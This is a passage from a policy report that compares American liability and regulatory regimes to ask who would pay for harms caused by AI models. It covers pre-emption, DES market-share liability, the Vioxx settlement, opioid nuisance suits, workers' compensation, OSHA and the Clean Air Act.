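|---|---|---|---|
| States may not add to or vary the federal requirements | High-risk medical devices | Probably only if the developer broke the licence terms | His family and health insurer, unless the home-care company pays |
| The licence does not affect product liability law | Non-prescription drugs | Yes | The developer or its insurer, if he wins |
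| Nothing on lawsuits | Prescription drugs | Yes, if the developer could have fixed the fault without permission | The developer or the machinist, depending on the rules for updates |
| A bar on suits over design, with a fund | Childhood vaccines | Not over the design | The fund, and through it the developers or their customers |

If Congress did not mention lawsuits in the statute, the rules on updates would decide many cases. If a developer could install a stronger check on doses immediately and notify the agency afterwards, as a brand-name drug maker can with a warning, it would have trouble claiming that federal law had stopped it from protecting the machinist. If it needed approval for every change, it could argue, as generic drug makers have, that federal law barred it from adding the check. Letting developers make urgent fixes without prior approval would preserve users' right to sue.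 It would also make models safer, because developers often correct faults after release.

The range of the agency's tests would also matter. Kavanaugh distinguished Durnell's case from a 2005 one in which Texas peanut farmers said a pesticide had damaged their crops. The EPA had not reviewed whether that pesticide worked, so its approval did not settle that question. If an AI agency tested only whether models could help with pathogens and cyberattacks, the machinist could argue that it had never considered insulin doses, while people infected with an engineered virus would be suing over a risk it had reviewed. A licence with a device-style clause might then protect the developer against the largest claims but not the smaller ones, as Illinois SB 3444 would have done.

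The rule in the Fosamax case could be a useful model for AI, because a drug maker gains protection only if it has given the regulator the evidence of danger and been refused permission to warn. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have a reason to report a worrying test result. Under the device rule, approval can protect a manufacturer even if the agency did not have all the evidence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that patients could not sue a consultant for allegedly deceiving the FDA to get bone screws onto the market, because punishing such fraud is the agency's job. People harmed by an AI developer that hid a bad test result from a licensing agency might likewise be unable to sue over the deception.

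A *savings clause*, which preserves other legal remedies, would give victims the clearest protection, but courts have sometimes read such clauses narrowly. The federal car safety law says that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still barred a suit over a 1987 car with no driver's airbag. The Transportation Department had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and five justices thought a state requirement to install airbags would interfere with that plan. An AI agency might give developers a similar choice of safeguards, so Congress would need to specify that the choice does not block lawsuits.

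Even if the licence protected the developer, the machinist could still sue the home-care company, because no federal rule would have stopped the company from having a nurse check each dose. But he could collect only what the company or its insurer could pay.

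## Who paid for the harms of drugs on the market

When a regulator's approval does not block a lawsuit, a patient still has to prove that a particular company's drug caused the injury. That can be impossible if many companies sold the same pill, or if people who never took it also get the illness. American courts have faced one or both problems with the pregnancy drug DES, the painkiller Vioxx and prescription opioids. How the courts handled these problems determined how much of the harm the companies paid for.

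### DES and market-share liability

Doctors prescribed DES from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriages, and between 1.5 and 3 million pregnant women took it. Some of their daughters developed a fast-spreading cancer of the vagina or cervix at least ten years after exposure in the womb. By 1980, when the Supreme Court of California decided *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, hundreds and perhaps thousands of daughters had the cancer, and many more had precancerous growths.

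About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula. Judith Sindell sued 11 of them after she developed a bladder tumour, but neither she nor the companies could tell who had made the pills her mother took. Almost every earlier DES suit had failed for that reason.

In a 1948 case, two hunters had fired carelessly towards a third man, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that his shot was not the one. That rule did not fit 200 companies, because the one that made the pills might not be among those sued. The judges also refused to hold each company liable for the whole industry's standards, partly because the FDA had shaped them.

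They decided instead that each company should pay in proportion to its share of DES sales for preventing miscarriage. Suppose a jury values a daughter's injury at $1 million. Company A sold 40% of the DES her mother might have taken, B sold 25% and C sold 15%. A pays $400,000, B pays $250,000 and C pays $150,000. Companies that have closed or that she cannot sue sold the other 20%. In 1988 the same court ruled that defendants do not have to cover that share, so she and her health insurer bear the last $200,000. A company pays nothing if it proves it could not have made the pills her mother took, as one did by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

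Company A may not have caused this daughter's injury, and Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even when it was probably innocent. But if 100 daughters with the same $1 million loss all sue, A's pills probably injured about 40 of them, and A pays $40 million, the cost of 40 injuries. Although the rule is unfair in a single case, each company's total payments roughly match the harm it caused, as long as most of the injured sue.

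The plaintiff has to sue companies that together sold a "substantial" share. The court never set a figure, but it ruled in 1985 that suing a single company with 10% of sales was not enough. Courts in New York, Washington, Florida and Wisconsin adopted their own versions, and in Wisconsin a jury can consider how carefully each company behaved. Courts in Illinois, Iowa, Missouri, Ohio and Rhode Island refused, mainly because they still required plaintiffs to prove who caused the injury. A daughter in Iowa could therefore recover nothing for an injury that would have entitled her to most of her losses in California.

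Few courts have used the rule for anything except DES, because few products are interchangeable. New Hampshire did use it against Exxon over MTBE, a petrol additive that had polluted the state's groundwater. The jury put the damage at about $816 million and Exxon's market share at about 29%, so Exxon owed $236 million.

The manufacturers of DES and their insurers paid the daughters of women who took the drug, and the daughters' lawyers took a share. Nobody has published a total, since many companies settled privately. A woman born in 1950 could not use the California rule until she was 30, and the rule only allowed her case to go to trial.

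### Vioxx and the heart attacks nobody could trace

Insurance Journal (2007) reported that Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after five years on the market, when its researchers found that the drug doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The maker of the pills was known, but heart attacks are common, and a doctor examining a patient could not tell whether Vioxx had caused that patient's heart attack.

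Researchers could estimate the total harm from Vioxx. David Graham of the FDA led *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), which used patient records from Kaiser Permanente, a large health insurer and hospital group in California. Vioxx users had about 59% more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths than users of its rival Celebrex, and at high doses their risk was about 3.6 times that of Celebrex users. Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. About 44% of such cases are fatal, which implies 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a similar number of cases, about 100,000 heart attacks, but only 10,000 deaths.

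These averages are hard to use as evidence in an individual lawsuit. Suppose 1,000 Vioxx users had heart attacks. If the drug raised their risk by 59%, it caused about 370 of the heart attacks, so each patient has a 37% chance that Vioxx caused theirs. A civil plaintiff has to show that the drug was more likely than not the cause, so all 1,000 lose, and Merck pays nothing for the 370 heart attacks its drug caused. At the high dose the chance is 72%, so all 1,000 could win, including about 280 whose heart attacks Vioxx did not cause.

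The dividing line is a doubled risk, at which the chance that the drug caused a patient's injury is exactly 50%. Texas made this a rule, which Mondaq's *Texas Supreme Court Imposes Strict Standards Governing Use of Epidemiological Evidence* explains through the case of Leonel Garza. Garza, who was 71 and had had heart disease for 20 years, died of a heart attack less than a month after he started taking Vioxx. A jury awarded his family $7 million in compensation and $25 million in punitive damages, and state law cut the punitive damages to $750,000. The Texas Supreme Court overturned the whole award in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza* (2011) because the family lacked reliable studies showing a doubled risk at his dose after such short use.

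Merck fought nearly every Vioxx claim at first. After 18 trials, most of which it won, it agreed in November 2007 to pay $4 billion for heart attacks and $850 million for strokes. The deal would take effect only if 85% of the main groups of plaintiffs accepted, according to Fortune's *Merck’s $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* (2007). More than 99% of those eligible joined.

Claimants did not have to prove that Vioxx had caused their injury, but they had to pass three "gates" (Vioxx Claims Administrator, 2009). Hospital records had to confirm a heart attack or stroke, a pharmacy or doctor had to have supplied at least 30 pills within 60 days, and the patient had to have received pills shortly before the injury. Administrators then awarded points for age, severity of injury and length of use, and deducted points for other risk factors, such as smoking.

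The settlement's administrators reported that each heart attack point was worth $1,865, according to the transcript of a federal court hearing, *In re: Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (2010). A claimant who scored 200 points and lost half of them because he smoked and had high blood pressure received about $186,500, almost exactly the average payment. The deductions reduced payments to people who were likely to have had a heart attack anyway. In effect, the settlement paid claimants according to the probability that Vioxx had caused their heart attacks, which a Texas jury could not do.

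Administrators accepted 33,075 of the 48,362 claims they reviewed. The 20,611 successful heart attack claims equal 15% to 23% of Graham's estimate of extra cases, and some of those claimants would have had heart attacks even without Vioxx. If Merck had paid the average award for every extra case in that estimate, the total would have been $16 billion to $26 billion instead of $4 billion. Anyone who had not sued or reserved the right to sue before the settlement was announced received nothing.

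Merck's insurance covered at most about $630 million, so its shareholders bore most of the cost, which came to roughly two years of Vioxx sales. The judge capped lawyers' fees at 32%. Heart attack claimants kept about $127,000 on average, and some had to repay a health insurer or Medicare from that. Payments began in August 2008 and had mostly finished by June 2010, four to eleven years after the injuries.

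### Why governments sued over opioids

Families of people who died from opioids seldom won suits against the companies, because doctors had written the prescriptions, many users had obtained pills illegally, and a death might follow years of drugs from several sources. States, counties and cities sued instead for public nuisance, which did not require them to show which company's pills had killed which resident. They argued that the companies had flooded whole communities with opioids and should pay to repair the damage.

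The strongest evidence came from Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County, where more than one in ten of the 150,000 residents had been addicted. Three distributors handled 90% of the country's opioids, and federal rules required them to report suspicious orders. AmerisourceBergen set each pharmacy's monthly limit at three times its recent average. Between 2007 and 2011 it logged 775 orders above the limit from one Cabell County pharmacy and reported 16 of them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *City of Huntington, West Virginia v. Amerisourcebergen Drug Corporation* (2025). All three distributors often raised a pharmacy's limit when the pharmacy got close to it.

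The same three distributors agreed to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion, and the drug maker Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion (Carrier Management, 2025). Settlements with other manufacturers and pharmacy chains brought the total close to $60 billion, according to a plaintiffs' lawyer in ABA Journal's *Opioid suits can't be based on nuisance law in Ohio*. Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, went bankrupt. The distributors have 18 years to pay. If they pay the full $21 billion in equal instalments and money earns 5% a year, that is equivalent to paying about $13.6 billion up front.

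Governments must spend most of the money on responses to the epidemic, such as addiction treatment. Bereaved families receive nothing directly. Taxpayers also help pay, because companies can deduct from their taxable income the money they spend on repairing harm. At the 21% federal rate, every $1 billion a company deducts can cost the Treasury $210 million.

Economists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that opioid addiction and fatal overdoses cost about $1 trillion in 2017. Most of that is the value they assigned to lost lives and years spent addicted. The total also includes harm from heroin and illegal fentanyl, which the defendants did not sell. Prescription opioids were involved in about a third of that year's opioid deaths. If they also accounted for a third of the cost, the $60 billion would cover about two months of their 2017 cost.

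The nuisance claims did much worse in court. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson because the company had sold a lawful product. In 2024 Ohio's highest court ruled that the state's product liability statute had abolished nuisance claims over products (Dechert, 2024), which removed the basis for a $650 million judgment against three pharmacy chains. Maine's highest court also rejected a nuisance claim over opioids.

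The Supreme Court of Maryland followed in March 2026 with *Express Scripts, Inc., et al. v. Anne Arundel County, Maryland* (2026). The judges found that dispensing opioids does not interfere with a right the whole public shares, and that detailed state and federal rules already govern pharmacies. They worried about exposing "an endless list of manufacturers, distributors, and retailers" to suits over misused products. A month later the court threw out Baltimore's $152 million verdict against two distributors, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Top Court Nixes Baltimore’s $152 Million Opioid Public Nuisance Verdict* (2026).

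Huntington and Cabell County stayed out of the national settlement, hoping to win more. They lost at trial in 2022, but the Fourth Circuit revived their case in October 2025, holding that West Virginia law allows such a claim. Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Distributors Must Face $2.5 Billion Suit After Ruling* (2025) reported that they want $2.5 billion, or about $17,000 per resident. In March 2026, nine years after the suit was filed, the two sides were still arguing over what the appeals court had meant. The governments that settled got their money largely because the companies could not be sure how the courts would rule.

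### Fines, and executives who did not know

Federal prosecutors can also punish drug companies under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which the FDA enforces. In 2011 Merck agreed to pay $950 million over Vioxx. It pleaded guilty to promoting the drug for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, and paid a criminal fine of about $322 million. The other $628 million settled civil claims by the federal government and the states, whose health programmes had bought the drug.

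Heart attack patients received none of Merck's penalty, which was about a fifth of the private settlement. Federal criminal fines generally go into the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services such as shelters and counselling for victims of other crimes. Merck pleaded guilty over its marketing, not over the heart attacks.

The act also reaches individual executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, who was fined $250 after FDA inspectors found rats and mice in a Baltimore warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he had taken part or meant any harm, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not do so. An executive who was powerless to act has a defence.

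The rule has since led to heavier penalties. In 2007 three executives of a Purdue company pleaded guilty as responsible officers to the misleading marketing of OxyContin. They agreed to pay $34.5 million, which went to Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit, and a judge put them on probation. Purdue went on selling OxyContin, so the convictions did not prevent much of the harm that followed.

| Episode | Estimated harm | Known payment | Who received it | Delay |
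|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Hundreds or thousands of cancers, and many more precancerous growths | No public total | Daughters, mainly in states that relaxed the proof required | Often 20 years or more |
| Vioxx settlement | 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease | $4.85 billion | About 33,000 claimants, their lawyers and some health insurers | 4 to 11 years |
| Vioxx penalties | The same | $950 million | Federal and state governments | 7 years after withdrawal |
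| Opioid settlements | About $1 trillion in 2017, including illegal drugs | Nearly $60 billion promised | Mostly states and local governments | Some instalments due in the late 2030s |

No American statute makes the head of an AI developer criminally liable for failing to prevent a dangerous release. A Park rule for AI would not compensate victims, but it could influence a developer whose assets are far smaller than the harm it might cause, because an executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to an insurer or to customers.

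### When several developers' models are involved

Suppose an attacker shuts down a hospital's drug pumps and a patient is injured. If investigators can tell from logs that he used one developer's model to find the flaw and another's to write the code, the patient does not need the DES rules. Ordinary negligence law can hold both developers liable if both were careless and both contributed to the injury, although many states limit what each pays to its share of the blame.

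Market-share liability would matter if investigators knew that one of three models had written the code but not which one. But models, unlike DES pills, are not identical. Suppose the damages are $1 million. Developer A handles 60% of all use, and its model complies with 1% of dangerous requests in a standard test. B handles 30% and complies with 4%, and C handles 10% and complies with 10%. By market share, A would pay $600,000 and C $100,000. If the court multiplied each share by the failure rate, A would pay about $214,000, B $429,000 and C $357,000, which is much closer to the odds that each model wrote the code.

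Wisconsin's version of the rule leaves the most room for such an adjustment. A judge elsewhere would have to invent the adjustment and trust the test. The rule also works badly for models that anyone can download, because nobody knows how much people use them.

Statistical evidence works better for separate injuries to many chatbot users. In a hypothetical case, 10 million teenagers use chatbots, and 1,000 of them would die by suicide each year anyway. If chatbots raised the risk by 20%, there would be 200 more deaths a year. The chance that chatbots caused any one of the 1,200 deaths would be 17%, so under the Texas rule no family could win on the statistics alone. If developers instead paid each family a sixth of a $5 million loss, they would pay $1 billion in total, which equals the loss from the 200 additional deaths. They could divide that total according to how much each teenager had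 used each chatbot.

American courts rarely award damages that way, but the Vioxx settlement came close. Account records could replace the pharmacy records. Estimating the 20% is harder. Graham had the medical records of a whole health system, and researchers would need to link similar records to data on chatbot use, which developers hold. They would also have to allow for the possibility that unhappy teenagers use chatbots more. However, some families have better evidence than any Vioxx patient did, because they have the chatbot conversations.

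A large settlement is possible because public nuisance is the only one of the three theories that does not require a state to link one model to one victim, and because a few companies dominate AI, as a few dominated opioid distribution. Maryland's reasoning about lawful products that people misuse would count heavily against the claim. Its other reason, that detailed rules already govern pharmacies, would not apply because no comparable rules govern AI models.

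Ohio's ruling creates a problem for governments that argue both that a chatbot is a product and that it is a nuisance, as Florida does in its own courts. In a state with a statute like Ohio's, a decision that a chatbot is a product would let the machinist with the insulin overdose sue over its design. The same decision could end the state's nuisance claim, which is the best chance of recovering the public costs of harm that no single victim can trace.

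## Who pays for workplace injuries under OSHA

Most American workers who get hurt on the job cannot sue their employer, however careless it was, whereas a patient injured by a drug can try to sue the manufacturer. Injured workers instead receive limited benefits without having to prove fault, while OSHA inspects workplaces and fines employers for unsafe conditions. The workplace is therefore the longest-running American test of whether inspections, fines and automatic benefits can replace lawsuits.

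### The bargain behind workers' compensation

In the early twentieth century an injured worker had to sue, and usually lost. The employer could defeat the claim by showing that the worker had been careless, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker had known the job was dangerous. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer who studied job deaths around Pittsburgh, reported in 1910 that employers had paid $100 or less for more than half of the married men killed. Employers feared the occasional large verdict.

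States began replacing workers' injury lawsuits against their employers with workers' compensation in 1911, and by 1948 every state had a programme. The employer buys insurance, or insures itself if it is large enough, and the insurer pays for injuries that arise from the job, even when the worker was careless. In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer, with narrow exceptions such as when the employer meant to cause the injury. Texas lets most private employers go without the insurance, but their workers can then sue them for negligence.

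The programmes aim to cover all of a worker's medical bills and roughly half to two-thirds of lost wages. They pay nothing for pain, lost fringe benefits or work the person can no longer do at home. Suppose the machinist had suffered his $1 million injury at his lathe instead of through an insulin overdose. A programme that replaced two-thirds of his wages would pay the $400,000 in hospital bills and $400,000 of the $600,000 in lost earnings, and he would bear the other $200,000. The $800,000 he received would be more than the roughly $667,000 he had left, after his lawyer's fee, from winning a lawsuit against the insured home-care company. In practice he would probably get less, because states cap the weekly payment and many limit how long it lasts.

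Workers' compensation programmes covered nearly 150 million jobs in 2023 and paid $64.1 billion in benefits (Murphy and Welch, *Workers' Compensation*, 2026). They cost employers roughly $107 billion, or $0.98 for every $100 of covered pay. Part of the difference goes to insurers' expenses and profits, and part pays for benefits that fall due later. No federal law sets standards for the state programmes (National Academy of Social Insurance, *Workers' Compensation*, 2024), so compensation for the same injury can be much higher in one state than in another.

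Employers pay the premiums for workers' compensation insurance, but they may pass the cost on to workers. In a 1991 study of several occupations where this insurance was expensive, the economists Jonathan Gruber and Alan Krueger found that employers recovered most of the cost by paying lower wages.

### A broad duty and small fines

Workers' compensation pays after an injury, but Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970 to prevent injuries, and created OSHA to enforce it. Employers must follow the agency's specific standards, such as those on machine guards and toxic dust. Where no standard applies, the act's *general duty clause* requires them to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm". Under this clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a practical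 remedy existed.

Heat killed an estimated 530 workers in 2024, according to the union federation AFL-CIO's 35th annual "Death on the Job" report. OSHA had no heat standard that year, so it had to prove the danger case by case.

Section 4(b)(4) of the act leaves state compensation laws and employers' other liabilities unchanged. A worker cannot sue under the act itself, and an employer that obeys OSHA gains no new protection from lawsuits. By contrast, John Durnell lost his Roundup award because the federal pesticide statute overrode his claim. A worker who can sue someone other than the employer, such as the maker of a machine, may be able to use a breach of an OSHA standard as evidence of negligence.

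The maximum fine is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one, according to OSHA. An employer that fails to fix a hazard by the deadline can owe another $16,550 a day. Congress linked the maximums to inflation in 2015, but they did not rise in 2026. *OSHA Penalties Won't Increase in 2026* (Dave Johnson, 2026) explains that a government shutdown had prevented publication of the inflation figure the increase depends on. The Biden administration wanted maximums of $70,000 and $700,000, as JD Supra reported, but Congress did not adopt them.

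Most fines are far below the limit. Under OSHA's policy, the fine for a serious violation can be as low as $1,221 (OSHA, 2025). OSHA arrives at that minimum by starting from the lowest level of severity and applying every reduction it allows (OSHA, 2026). The AFL-CIO found that the average fine for a serious violation in Wisconsin was $4,396.

Such fines give an employer little reason to act before an inspector arrives. At recent staffing levels, federal OSHA would need well over a century to inspect every workplace once. If an employer has a 1-in-150 chance of inspection each year and would be fined the Wisconsin average for a missing machine guard, its expected fine is about $29 a year. An employer that considered only the fine would not install a guard that costs $500 a year.

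Insurance premiums provide a stronger incentive, because many employers pay more after their workers make claims. But an employer can avoid much of that increase by giving dangerous jobs to temporary workers, whose staffing agency buys the insurance. In Washington state, temporary workers in construction and manufacturing had twice the injury rate of regular employees, according to OSHA's *Adding Inequality to Injury* (2015).

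Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the act if an employer's wilful violation of a specific standard kills a worker. A first conviction carries at most six months in prison, and a company can be fined up to $500,000. The provision does not cover non-fatal injuries or breaches of the general duty clause. Federal prosecutors brought fewer than 150 such cases in the act's first half century. Under food and drug law, by contrast, prosecutors did not have to prove wilfulness to convict John Park, a supermarket president, over rats in a warehouse.

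### How much of the cost reaches employers

In *Workers' Compensation Benefits and Shifting Costs for Occupational Injury and Illness*, Leigh and Marcin (2012) estimated how the cost of workplace injuries and illnesses in 2007 was divided among those who bore it. The total was $249.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was medical care. The rest was lost earnings, lost fringe benefits and the value of lost work at home.

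| Who paid | Medical costs | Lost earnings, benefits and home work | All costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | 44.5% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Workers and their families | 8.7% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| Private insurance outside workers' compensation | 21.2% | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Federal government | 18.7% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
| State and local governments | 7.0% | 4.7% | 5.4% |

OSHA used these shares in its 2015 paper and concluded that workers, their families and taxpayers were subsidising unsafe employers. The Department of Labor's *Half of Workplace Injury and Illness Costs Are Borne by Injured Workers* (2015) also relied on them, so the three publications share a single estimate.

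That estimate rests on large assumptions. Leigh and Marcin had no records of who paid the medical bills that compensation didn't cover, so they divided those bills in the same proportions as national health spending. They assumed that employers never report 40% of cases. They also counted $43.5 billion of lost cooking, childcare and other work at home, and assigned all of it to families. Without that item, the families' share falls from 50% to about 39%, while compensation's share rises to only 25%.

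One reason is that the benefits are limited. OSHA cites a study of New Mexico workers who received wage benefits but still lost an average of 15% of what they would have earned over the ten years after their injuries, or nearly $31,000.

Many other workers receive no benefits. Several studies found that fewer than 40% of eligible workers applied. Some of the others feared for their jobs or did not know their rights. Even among Californians whose employers had recorded an amputation, a third received no compensation. Workers with occupational illnesses are compensated much less often, because their illnesses often appear years after they have left the job. OSHA cites an estimate that as many as 97% of them go uncompensated.

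Newer research supports the finding that costs shift to other payers, though it covers only workers aged 65 or over. In *Medicare work-related injuries*, McFalls, Virnig and colleagues (2025) identified 13,039 people in Medicare records who were hurt at work between 2016 and 2019. Workers' compensation had paid towards at least one claim for only 16% of them. The others paid an average of $778 themselves over 90 days, compared with $447 for those with compensation. The 16% probably understates how often compensation pays, because an injury it covered in full might never appear in Medicare's records. Some of the patients may also have been self-employed, with no right to workers' compensation.

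National totals still do not break down costs by payer. The National Safety Council's *Work Injury Costs* estimates that injuries cost $181.4 billion in 2024, including $64.5 billion in administrative expenses and $54.9 billion in lost wages and productivity. The AFL-CIO estimates $177 billion to $354 billion a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

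Injured workers in Australia bear much of the cost too. An official estimate quoted in *Characterising the Burden of Work-Related Injuries in South Australia* put their share at 74% in 2012–13, although differences in method make it hard to compare Australia with the United States.

### What inspections and publicity achieve

Inspections can be useful even when fines are low. California's safety agency picks some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, and David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson used this to test the effect of inspections in a 2012 paper in *Science*. Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where somebody has just been hurt, and injuries there would often fall even without an inspection.

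Researchers compared 409 workplaces that received a random inspection between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury claims by 9.4% and the cost of those claims by 26%. The researchers found no noticeable increase in job losses, lost sales or closures among the inspected firms. They estimated that each inspection saved about $350,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, many times a typical fine.

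The study measured compensation claims, so it would have missed unclaimed injuries and nearly all occupational disease, and it covered only one state. It also cannot show whether managers were responding to the penalties or fixing what the inspector had pointed out.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied how publicity about one employer's violations affected other employers nearby. In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a threshold, $40,000 in most regions. Employers fined just above and just below the threshold were probably much alike apart from the press release, so Johnson compared what happened around each group. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. He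 also found evidence that employers were worried about how their workers would react.

This result applies best to fines near the threshold and to industries with several employers close together. It still suggests that publicizing a fine can have an effect even when the fine is too small to hurt the company. The Department of Labor, which oversees OSHA, continues to publish such notices. In June 2026 it named a Piggly Wiggly supermarket franchisee after a meat worker suffered an amputation (Department of Labor, 2026).

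Compensation itself may make workplaces safer, although the evidence is mixed. *Workers' Compensation and the Distribution of Occupational Injuries* followed 2,798 factories and found that higher benefits were associated with more injuries of most kinds but fewer deaths. Workers may report more injuries when benefits are better, or take less care. Deaths are much harder to exaggerate or hide, so fewer deaths are some evidence that employers took more care when injuries cost them more. *It may cost an arm and a leg* found that states with higher benefits also had lower death rates from 2015 to 2017, but those states may differ in other ways.

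Job deaths have fallen since Congress passed the act, from about 18 per 100,000 workers in 1970 to 3.4 by 2013. OSHA did not cause all of the decline, because the rate was already falling before 1970 and fewer Americans now work in mines and factories. The agency may also be becoming less effective. According to Common Dreams, the AFL-CIO says the second Trump administration has cut safety staffing to new lows, told inspectors to concentrate on advising employers, and expanded the discounts on fines. If the California result held elsewhere, every 100 inspections of that kind that OSHA did not do would cost about $35 million over five years, and injured workers and their families would bear much of that cost.

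### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. Many of the victims were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit.

OSHA found more than 300 violations, and BP agreed to pay $21.4 million, then the agency's largest fine. BP made about $22 billion that year, so the fine equalled less than nine hours of profit. In 2009 OSHA concluded that BP had not made all the repairs it had promised and proposed another $87.4 million in fines. BP agreed to pay $50.6 million of that in 2010 and $13 million in 2012. It also pleaded guilty to a crime under the Clean Air Act, which has much heavier criminal penalties than OSHA's statute, and paid a $50 million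 fine. The fines totaled about $135 million.

BP set aside more than $1.6 billion for the claims of injured people and bereaved families, about twelve times the fines. All 15 people who died worked for contractors rather than BP, so workers' compensation law did not protect BP from their families' lawsuits. BP's own injured employees could generally claim only compensation benefits from the company, even for the same injuries.

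Eva Rowe, who lost both parents in the explosion, settled her lawsuit on terms that required BP to release internal documents. But the threat of lawsuits had not made the refinery safe. The site had recorded 23 deaths in the previous 30 years, and federal investigators blamed the explosion on cost-cutting and poor safety management.

Companies in Texas can now limit this exposure. In 2009 the state's highest court ruled that a plant owner that arranges compensation insurance for its contractors' workers can gain an employer's immunity. After a similar explosion at a plant with this arrangement, the families of contract workers who died could still seek punitive damages for gross negligence, but most of the injured could claim only compensation benefits.

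### The wait for a silica standard

OSHA's specific standards are easier to enforce than the general duty clause, but writing one can take decades. Workers who cut stone, concrete or brick breathe in silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause cancer. In 1974 the federal institute that researches workplace safety recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA adopted that limit 42 years later, in 2016, after the White House had held a draft of the rule for two and a half years. Until then, older limits allowed about twice as much dust in factories and about five times as much on building sites.

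OSHA estimated that the new limit would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. By that estimate, each year of delay led to about 600 additional deaths, most of them long after the exposure. An employer that met the old limit broke no rule, and OSHA generally cannot use the general duty clause where a specific standard applies.

Suppose a stonemason breathed the dust in 1990 and fell ill in 2015, after he retired. To receive workers' compensation, he would have to connect the illness to a job he had left years before, perhaps at a firm that had closed. If he could not, Medicare would pay most of his hospital bills, and he and his family would pay the rest. The employer would have saved the cost of ventilation and paid nothing for his illness.

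Workers in this position can sue the companies that supplied the sand, tools or stone, much as others sued asbestos manufacturers. In 2024 a Los Angeles jury valued the losses of a countertop cutter with ruined lungs at $52.4 million in a case against makers and sellers of stone slabs. But lawsuits can also go wrong. In 2005 a federal judge in Texas overseeing about 10,000 silica claims found that doctors, lawyers and screening companies had manufactured diagnoses for money.

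### What members of the public would not get

New AI laws, like OSHA, rely on general duties and modest fines. California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million, about 60 times OSHA's maximum for a serious violation, but the Texas City case shows that even a record fine can matter little to a very large company.

Inspections could work better on developers than on ordinary employers, because OSHA has millions of workplaces to cover, while an AI agency could visit every frontier developer several times a year. The California study gives some reason to think such visits would reduce harm even if fines stayed small. But the inspectors in that study could look for known hazards, such as an unguarded blade, and an AI inspector may not know what to look for. The silica example is also a reason not to rely on detailed standards, because developers replace their models in months.

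A general duty on AI developers would apply even without a specific standard, but OSHA's version covers only hazards that the employer or its industry recognises. A developer that avoided studying whether its chatbot encourages self-harm might argue that nobody had recognised the danger. Lawmakers could prevent this defence by requiring developers to test for such hazards.

Publicity may be harder to copy in AI regulation. OSHA names the employer and describes the violation, and the effect Johnson found depends on other employers reading about it. Under SB 53, developers report critical incidents to the state in confidence, and the public receives an anonymous summary. Releasing developers' names after an investigation would cost the state very little.

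The largest difference is that the public has no equivalent of workers' compensation. A worker whose hand is crushed by an AI-controlled warehouse robot receives medical care and part of his wages from his employer's insurer. He can also sue the robot's maker or the model's developer, since neither employs him. If he wins, his employer's insurer can usually recover what it paid, so the developer may bear the cost. The machinist who took the wrong insulin dose at home gets no such benefits.

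Copying workers' compensation for the home-care patient would require deciding who must buy the insurance. An employer's payroll identifies the workers to cover and provides the basis for the premium. The home-care company has a list of its patients, so a state could require it to insure them. Nobody has a list of the people whom an engineered virus or a power cut might harm, so a fund for them would need a levy on the developers.

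An employer's immunity from lawsuits also comes with a duty to pay benefits, which Illinois SB 3444 would not have imposed on developers.

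## Who pays for air pollution under the Clean Air Act

Unlike an injured worker, who knows which employer's insurer to claim from, a woman with asthma who lives downwind of forty power stations and two motorways does not know whose pollution put her in hospital, or whether she would have had the attack anyway. Someone who loses work to automation, or votes in an election full of AI-generated disinformation, has much the same problem. The Clean Air Act is therefore the best American test of whether the law can charge many sources for harm that they spread over many people.

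Congress passed the act in its modern form in 1970 and strengthened it in 1990. The EPA limits how much of each main pollutant the outdoor air may contain, and states must make plants cut their emissions in counties that exceed the limits. The EPA also sets emission standards for new cars and large plants. Companies must pay to prevent pollution and can face fines for breaking the rules, but no fund pays people who fall ill from pollution the rules allow.

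### Cleaner air and the workers who lost by it

The EPA's 2011 study, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, compared a model of the country under the 1990 amendments with one in which pollution controls stayed as they were in 1990. It projected that by 2020 the amendments would prevent about 230,000 early deaths and 17 million lost working days a year. The EPA valued the benefits in 2020 at about $2 trillion, more than 30 times the cost of about $65 billion.

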